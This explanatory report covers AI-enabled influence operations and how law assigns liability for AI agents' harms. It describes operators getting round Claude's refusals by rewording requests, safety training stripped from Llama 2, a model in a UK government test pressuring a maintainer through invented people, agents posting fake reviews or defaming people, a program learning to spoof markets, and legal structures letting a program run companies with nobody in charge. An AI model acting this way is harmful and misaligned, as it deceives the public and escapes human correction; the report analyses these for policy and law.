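Refusals work best when a request is openly malicious. Claude declined to create large numbers of fake personas for the operator who was planning attacks on Uyghur journalists. Other operators got around its objections by describing the same work differently. When Claude pointed out that the Central African radio station's staff scores depended partly on politics, the Russian operators gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. In a Russian state media operation, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

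A request that serves a propaganda campaign often looks harmless. A translator, a student and a propagandist might all ask for the same French version of an article about Africa. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls such requests a "gray zone" and says the company looks at how an account behaves over time instead of judging each request alone. A hundred articles under invented bylines are suspicious even if each one is harmless. To monitor accounts this way, the company's systems also examine honest users' conversations, and its investigators may read some of them.

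When Anthropic identifies an operation, it bans the accounts, trains its detection systems on what it has learned, and gives other companies details such as website addresses and account names. Outside tips led it to two of the nine influence operations it described in September 2026. Researchers following the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed it to the radio station, and OpenAI's tip about a returning offender led it to the Kenyan operation.

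### Operators who come back

Bans by AI developers also do little when an operator can easily replace an account. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories, or about ten per account. Anthropic expects him to try again and has built detectors for his methods, because a ban on a name or email address would barely slow him down. The company also blocks access from Iran, but Iranian operators got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location.

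An operator can also use someone else's account. In one of the hacking cases in the same report, criminals stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use a model at the owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks. Banning the account would have stopped the criminals but also cut off the company that owned it.

In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News, which was probably run by a marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operation returned the following year under the same invented news brands, including Newstop Africa. This time it used ChatGPT mainly for text and video scripts, and made the videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI banned it again.

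The second version still had little influence, perhaps because the bans helped keep it small or because its content was unappealing. OpenAI lowered its rating of the original operation from Category Three to Category Two on the Breakout Scale after the French agency VIGINUM and others found that its "partnerships" with British websites were probably fictitious.

Some operators move between developers. One influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 involved the same people as one OpenAI had already disrupted. Sharing information can help developers recognize customers that another company has banned. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. That count is evidence that the company was looking for misuse, but it doesn't measure what share of the misuse it found.

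### Models that anyone can download

None of this monitoring works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't see the prompts, close an account or withdraw the model. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo that training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid it in a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

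Commercial models are still better and need no equipment, which helps explain why so many propagandists keep using them despite the risk of exposure. But an influence campaign doesn't need the best model. The strongest downloadable models are only months behind, and in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model small enough to run on a laptop was nearly as persuasive as GPT-4o. If commercial developers became much stricter, some operators would probably switch to open-weight models and no longer appear in the developers' reports.

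An operator who switches to an open-weight model still needs accounts, phone numbers and internet addresses to reach anyone. Companies that rent out computers could also look for misuse of open-weight models running on them, but they can't monitor models that operators run on their own computers.

### US law

The most important US law here, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects platforms by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post. If a fake account on X falsely accuses a baker of poisoning customers, the baker can sue whoever runs the account but generally can't sue X, even if X ignored complaints. The law also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so they can delete suspected bots with little fear of being sued.

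The protection has limits. It doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it doesn't cover content that the platform itself helped to create. If a shopping site's own AI summarised the baker's reviews and invented the poisoning, Section 230 would probably not protect the summary. (Whether an AI developer has to pay for harm its model causes is a separate question.)

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court ruled that it did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. In 2025, another court ruled for Meta in a case about its recommendations. If the first view prevailed, platforms might face more claims over posts from fake accounts that their algorithms had promoted. The victim would still need a valid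 claim, such as defamation, because no general federal law requires platforms to look for fake accounts.

Since July 2019, California's bot disclosure law has banned using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies only to websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and it puts no duty on the platforms.

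The law wouldn't cover many of the cases in earlier sections. The bakery's agent could pose as five customers on a small local forum without breaking it, because the forum has too few visitors for the law to apply. Nor would it cover an agent that harasses a journalist, because the agent isn't selling anything or trying to influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an account that runs with little or no human involvement, so someone who pastes in AI-written posts by hand, as the Kenyan operator probably did, isn't using one. It also requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to show if the initiator asked only for more customers.

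### EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they don't know about, but they must act quickly once they learn of them. They have no general duty to monitor everything users post.

Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must consider how fake accounts and automated manipulation add to those risks. Independent auditors check their work, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not require platforms to remove every bot, so a platform with many fake accounts may still be complying if its precautions are reasonable.

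In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. One reason was that X sold its blue tick without properly checking who was buying it, so users couldn't judge whether an account was genuine. An account with a blue tick had helped to spread the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. The Commission also objected to X's advertising records and the obstacles it created for researchers. The tick is relevant to the cost condition because it made a fake account's posts more valuable for a small monthly fee.

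Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the work of disclosure between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally:

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | When this is obvious |
| Provider | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them | Tools that only help with ordinary editing |
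| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes | Limited disclosure for art and satire |
| Deployer | Disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest | When a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

An amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks if their systems were already on the market in August. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

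Article 50 should make AI agents easier to recognise when their operators are honest. If a bakery's official agent answers customers in Paris, they should learn that it is an AI. The article will do less against operators who are already hiding, since someone in another country who invents voters is unlikely to label them. Marks that identify text as AI-generated are also fragile, because another model can rephrase the text. Article 50 does not require disclosure from an employee who writes fake comments by hand.

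### Free speech

Anonymity has long protected people with unpopular opinions. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring everyone to prove their identity before posting would face the same objection. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

Bot disclosure laws require less, since an operator can reveal that an account is automated without giving a name. They can still cause problems for people wrongly accused of being bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of California's law that would have made platforms investigate and remove unlabelled bots. It argued that real people might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. Legislators removed that requirement, which protected anonymous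 users but also meant that the companies best able to find bots did not have to help enforce the law.

The US Constitution may also limit what governments can order platforms to do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. A law that told platforms how to rank posts from suspected bots could therefore face a court challenge. Critics of the EU's Digital Services Act worry that a vague duty to protect public debate will lead platforms to remove lawful opinions to avoid fines.

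Schroeder and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having platforms look for fake identities and coordination rather than judge whether what people say is true. That is a better basis for removal, but it isn't neutral in practice, because coordination detectors can flag one political side far more often than another. They acknowledge that a government could use such rules selectively against platforms it dislikes, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to restrict it.

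Even sharing leads has become controversial in the US. Before the 2020 election, a State Department centre sent 15 tips to a research project that DiResta helped to run. She writes that the researchers considered nine worth passing to platforms, that none included a request to remove anything, and that the platforms ignored some of what the project sent. Critics called the arrangement censorship by proxy, because a company may feel pressure to act on a report that began with the government. DiResta was defending her own work, but Republican investigators in Congress had already published the documents she cites. The State Department centre and the Stanford group that ran the project have since closed.

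## Who is legally answerable for what the agent did

The rules for platforms do little for someone an agent has already harmed. A restaurant that loses customers to fake one-star reviews will want compensation, and a prosecutor who finds a manipulated share price will want somebody to charge. If an AI agent did the work, there may seem to be nobody to sue or charge. The argument runs as follows:

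1. Liability requires a person who did something harmful, and often one who meant to do it.
2. The agent did the harmful thing, and an agent is not a person.
3. The initiator is a person but did not choose what the agent did.
4. Therefore nobody is liable.

Legal scholars call it an accountability gap when no one can be held legally answerable for what an agent did. LoPucki reports that most commentators believe a substantial class of such cases exists, and expects some people to exploit the gap on purpose. Someone could give a program a general goal, such as making as much money as possible, and give up control of it at launch. If the program later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the person intended it, although they might still be able to bring a lesser charge of recklessly launching the program.

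### Testing the argument

Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, agrees that the law has a gap. He writes that most civil and criminal liability requires a harmful act and a culpable state of mind, and that courts have trouble finding either when a program causes the harm.

Some important legal claims don't require intent. A negligence claim requires carelessness, and the careless act can come long before the harm, for instance when someone launches an agent without any limits on what it may post. Other laws don't require fault at all. In the US, a business can sue a competitor for false advertising without proving that the competitor meant to deceive anyone.

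But indirect claims are harder to win. In 2015, a robot at a US car plant entered an area where it wasn't supposed to be and killed an employee, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies but couldn't just argue that one of them had killed her, so he had to find an earlier careless decision that led to her death. The case was still unresolved when Diamantis wrote.

An agent is not a person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no body to jail and no money of its own to pay a fine. This doesn't help the initiator much, because the agent is then a tool. Diamantis points out that a reckless driver can't escape a charge by saying that the car ran over the pedestrian. For there to be an accountability gap, the agent would have to be enough of a person to have acted instead of the initiator, but not enough of one to be a defendant.

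In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, according to *AB 316* (2025), a bill analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

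The most important part of the argument is the claim that the initiator didn't choose the act, which is sometimes true. How much it matters depends on what the initiator asked for and whether the relevant law requires intent.

### The bakery owner's fake reviews

Suppose the bakery owner's agent posts five reviews on a review website as customers who don't exist.

An owner who orders an agent to post fake reviews is legally answerable for them. The owner has knowingly used a tool to create the reviews, so the FTC can seek penalties under its review rule. Diamantis describes a similar case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed to fix prices and wrote programs to do it. One program found the lowest price from a seller outside the agreement and set a price just below it, and the other matched that price. The scheme ran largely without human involvement once the programs were working, but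 US prosecutors had no trouble bringing criminal charges because people had designed the programs to collude.

Now suppose the owner only told the agent to raise sales by any means. The FTC's ban on writing fake reviews doesn't mention knowledge, so a court that treats the agent's reviews as the bakery's own could find that the bakery broke the rule. Penalties, however, require actual knowledge or knowledge that a court can fairly infer from the circumstances. The words "by any means" would help the FTC prove knowledge, as would a weekly report from the agent listing the reviews. Switching off those reports to avoid learning about the reviews might not protect the owner, since US criminal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But an owner who had tested the agent, told it to be honest and checked its posts could plausibly avoid a penalty.

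In the hardest case, the owner puts the agent in charge of two companies and then gives up control of both. This does not undo what the owner did earlier. If the owner ordered fake reviews before letting go, the agent is still carrying out that order, much as a time bomb carries out the plan of whoever set it. If the owner only asked for more sales, a claimant could argue that it was careless to release an agent that nobody could correct. That argument weakens over time, because the owner could have foreseen fake reviews in the first month, but perhaps not what the agent would do three years later after switching to a different model.

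The remedies also change. A court can order a bakery owner to stop a supervised agent and punish the owner for refusing, but the owner of a released agent can't stop it. The claimant would have to ask the website to remove the reviews, or pursue the companies and any money they hold.

### Routes to a defendant

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Principals are often liable for what their agents do, and employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if the employee disobeyed instructions. If a bakery's human marketing assistant posted fake reviews against the owner's orders, the bakery could still be liable.

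This rule is hard to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. To hold a company liable through its employees, a claimant therefore has to find an employee who did something wrong. Diamantis explains that there may not be one, because the programmers may work for another company, the harm may come from an unexpected combination of one firm's software and another firm's use of it, and a program that learns from data can cause harm even if everyone involved was careful.

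Negligence avoids some of these problems because the claimant can challenge how the initiator set up and supervised the agent. The operator of the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer claimed not to have read the post before publication. That may be a defence if the operator is accused of ordering the attack, but it could be evidence of carelessness in a defamation case. Negligence is less useful to a bakery that loses sales to a competitor's fake reviews. Courts in the US and England generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, so the bakery would do better to sue for false advertising.

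Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless, but it is poorly suited to manipulation. Diamantis notes that many harmful programs are not products, because companies build them for their own use. The traditional US rule also covers physical harm to the user or the user's property, not the money a reader loses by buying a bad kettle after reading a fake review. A new EU directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and medically recognised psychological harm, which might help some victims of harassment. It doesn't cover purely financial losses.

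Diamantis proposes a different solution, which is to treat a program's actions as a company's if the company both controls the program and substantially benefits from it. Courts already attribute employees' actions to the company, since a company can't act by itself. Evidence of control would include the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the program.

Diamantis requires both control and benefit because either alone would hold the wrong people responsible. If control were enough, a social network would be responsible for a user's crime on its platform, even if the network gained nothing. A test based only on benefit would make people who use Google responsible for its search engine. Diamantis cites estimates that an average user values internet search at $17,500, while Google makes between $10 and $359 from each user.

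Under this test, the reviews would be the bakery's own act as long as the bakery could stop the agent and gained from its work, but not after the owner released the agent. The test is also awkward for influence-as-a-service, where a client pays a company to run a covert campaign. The posts would be the company's act because it controls the agent and earns a fee. The client gets the political benefit but may not control the agent, so a claimant would have to show that the client ordered the deception or helped with it.

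Diamantis's test is a proposal to judges, not current law. It settles only whether the company acted, so a claimant who needs to prove intent must still do so. In earlier work, he suggested that courts should infer a company's state of mind from patterns in its harmful conduct, whether people or programs carried it out.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has turned the Air Canada ruling's logic into a statute. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

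The law removes a defence, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. The law's main value may be to stop companies from trying that defence while courts are still unfamiliar with agents.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the blame. The technology lobby group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude such evidence, and legislators amended it to make clear that it doesn't. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

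The bakery owner therefore can't defend a claim in a Californian court solely by saying that the agent wrote the reviews by itself. But the owner can use many of the same facts to argue that nobody could have expected a marketing agent to invent customers. That defence should become harder to sustain as evidence accumulates that agents sometimes lie to make money. The law doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions. It also doesn't create any new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove every element of the underlying claim.

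### Intent and trading agents

US securities fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. The Supreme Court defined it in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and held that carelessness is not enough. Federal appeals courts generally also accept recklessness, which means ignoring a risk of misleading people that was either known to the defendant or too obvious to miss. The federal commodities regulator has said that the ban on spoofing in futures markets requires intent, and that recklessness is not enough.

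When a person designs the deception, their instructions can prove intent. At Michael Coscia's spoofing trial, the programmer he had hired testified that Coscia wanted orders that would act "like a decoy". In Byrd's simulation, a program learned to spoof without any such instruction. If a firm used such a program in a real market, prosecutors could show a pattern of large orders and quick cancellations but might find nobody who had planned it.

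EU law avoids part of this difficulty because regulators can penalize market manipulation without proving that anyone meant to mislead. Member states are required to make it a crime only in serious cases where the trader acted intentionally. Administrative fines can still be large, since the maximum for a company under national law must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

Here is how the rules might apply to a firm whose program places decoy orders:

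| What happened at the firm | US securities fraud | US spoofing ban for futures | EU administrative rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A manager asked for decoy orders | Intent | Intent | Manipulation |
| Staff saw repeated warnings about decoy orders and left the program running | Probably reckless | Disputed, since staff may have come to intend the cancellations | Manipulation |
| Staff tested the program carefully and saw no warning | Probably no violation | Probably no violation | Probably manipulation, though the firm's care could reduce the penalty |

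The EU approach leaves fewer cases in which no one is liable, but it can penalise a firm that did its best. The US approach protects such a firm, but it also protects one that avoids looking closely at what its program does, unless prosecutors can show that the danger was obvious.

In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), the law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that the US rules don't deter manipulation by such programs because they require scienter, which a program can't legally have. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), which pays more attention to Europe, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argue that traditional ideas of intent and causation work badly when even a program's developers can't explain its decisions. An effect-based rule makes intent less of an obstacle, but a regulator still has to show what the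 orders signalled to other traders. Such a rule may not help at all with the trading programs that learned to collude by holding back, since cautious orders don't obviously mislead anyone.

### Companies with nobody in charge

A released agent becomes more useful to its initiator if it controls a company. The company can open a bank account, sign contracts and sue people. LoPucki notes that an agent could use a fake human identity instead, but this would involve fraud that somebody might discover at any time. A company is a real legal person, and in some places people can form one within an hour or for as little as $70.

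The law professor Shawn Bayern showed how someone might set up such an arrangement using limited liability companies (LLCs), a common type of US company whose owners are called members. In the version that Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes for cases where the law requires an LLC to have members, the founder takes four steps:

1. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
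2. Each company adopts an operating agreement, its internal rulebook, that leaves its decisions to a program.
3. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Each company now has one member, the other company, and no person is left inside either of them.

Bayern also describes a way to keep human members while making them powerless. A founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to vote no every time, at most 980 could vote yes, so no change could pass.

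LoPucki accepted that the two-company method probably works and was alarmed by it. A company run by a program would have no human controller who might feel sympathy for its victims or fear prison. It could also copy itself cheaply. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. A company with a copy in all ten would expect one copy to survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be

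1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

LoPucki tested whether a US corporation needs a human director by registering a Delaware corporation whose founding document replaced the board of directors with an LLC. The state accepted the filing. This is good evidence that a company can manage a Delaware corporation, but it doesn't show that a court would let a program do so with no person behind it.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about AI regulation, doubts that courts would tolerate these companies. His objections, as Bayern reports them, mainly concern a simpler version in which the founder withdraws from a single LLC and leaves it with no members. Scherer argues that such a company stops being an LLC, because New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". He also argues that legislators plainly meant people to control LLCs, and that courts would reject a reading of the law that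 led to such an absurd result.

Bayern replies that a general definition can't override more specific provisions, and that New York's own statute lets an LLC exist for a time without members. A model law that several states have adopted allows 90 days without members, and Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that limit. A dissolved company also continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, sometimes for years, and can still sue and sell property during that time. The method only has to work in one state, since other states normally respect the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

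Bayern's reply is convincing about the wording of the statutes but less convincing about what judges would do. He argues that a court would have little reason to dissolve a program-run company that had peacefully owned a house for eight months. A judge might be more willing to dissolve one that had spent that time posting fake reviews. Even then, Scherer's objection may matter less to the two-company method, because both companies have members. Bayern says Scherer appears to accept that this method would work in practice.

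A victim may be better off if the agent has a company. Bayern stresses that outsiders can still sue such a company, and that the state can regulate or dissolve it. If the program running the company can't hire a lawyer, the company may lose automatically. The victim can then collect whatever money the company has, which is more than anyone can get from a program running on an unknown computer.

Fraud is a harder case because courts normally find a company's intent in the minds of its employees, and this company may have no employees. Bayern leaves open whether such companies would make fraud too difficult to police, since fraud requires human intent.

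### The A-corp proposal

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting AI agents control companies, but only those whose human owners are on record. Such a company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would run it using a cryptographic key, and an action would be legally valid only if a digital certificate linked it to the A-corp.

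The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as letting one read the company's emails and another spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each agent's certificate against a public register before dealing with the agent. If an agent caused harm, the victim could identify the A-corp and, through it, the owner.

An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had given it too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered the harm would still be liable for it.

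The proposal is also meant to influence the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so paying damages makes an A-corp less able to pursue its goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect AI managers to avoid breaking the law and to keep careless or untrustworthy agents away from the company's money. They also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt. This theory concerns a market that doesn't exist yet, and it assumes that the agents can predict the penalties and care about the company's future funds.

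Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough. Agents could present false certificates, the people dealing with them might prefer anonymity or avoid asking questions, and accident victims never get a chance to check. They would therefore make registration compulsory for agents that take significant public actions, require businesses to check certificates, and eventually seek international agreement.

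These weaknesses are especially serious for manipulation. An agent that poses as a retired bus driver won't present a certificate showing that it is an agent, and the people who read its posts have no reason to ask for one. The sellers who supply its accounts already serve customers who want to stay anonymous. Compulsory certificates would help most where an agent has to pass an identity check anyway, such as at a bank or stockbroker.

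Limited liability creates another problem. If an A-corp had made the manipulator's $140,000 profit in the pump-and-dump example and paid it straight to its owner, the company might have had no money left by the time the victims sued. Existing law lets creditors recover some payments made to avoid debts, but they have to find the owner first.

### Claims against the developer

A victim who can't find whoever used the agent may sue the company that made the model. Platforms have broad immunity for what their users post, but an AI developer might not have it for text that its own model wrote.

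The clearest test of whether a developer is responsible for fake reviews left the question unresolved. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to deceive people. One feature generated reviews from very little information and added specific details the customer had not supplied. According to the FTC, some customers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials, and the FTC made the order final that December.

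Two of the five commissioners had voted against the complaint, objecting that the tool had legitimate uses and that the FTC didn't allege that anyone had posted the draft reviews. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency concluded that the complaint had not established a violation of the law.

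No court ruled on the case, so another regulator or a later FTC could try the same theory. The theory would probably work better against a company that advertised its product as a source of fake customers. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the deception, since the same model also helps real customers write honest reviews.

A proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by the news outlet Transformer, reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could have covered the software maintainer in the UK government's test, where Mythos 5 used invented people to pressure him or her, if the maintainer had suffered harm. The Act seems less suited to the bakery owner who orders fake reviews, because there the model does what its user wants. In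 December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft.

### Anonymous and foreign initiators

A victim with a sound claim may still get nothing if they can't find out who operated the agent. In the US, someone harmed by an anonymous account can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records. Courts usually want some evidence for the claim first, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The records may then lead only to an internet address, so the victim has to request records from another company. If the operator used a VPN and a rented phone number, the victim may be unable to trace them any further. For a small business, this search can easily cost more than the damage from a few fake reviews.

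A company can also hide the initiator's identity. In 2018, LoPucki complained that most US states registered companies without asking who owned them, so even the police couldn't get that information from the state. Congress later required many companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, as Arbel and colleagues note. Someone who set up Bayern's two companies in the US today would therefore not have to report an owner to the Treasury.

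Victims face further obstacles when whoever deployed the agent is in another country. A court needs authority over the defendant, and a victim who wins may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in US courts, with exceptions such as the one for commercial activity. American residents impersonated by a Chinese contractor might be able to name the contractor but have no way to collect damages.

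Being based abroad doesn't always protect people from prosecution. The crypto firm CLS Global, based in the United Arab Emirates, pleaded guilty in Boston, and Portugal arrested Gotbit's Russian founder and extradited him to the US. A police officer who runs fake accounts from an office in China is much harder to reach, as long as he keeps his money there and doesn't travel to a country that would extradite him.
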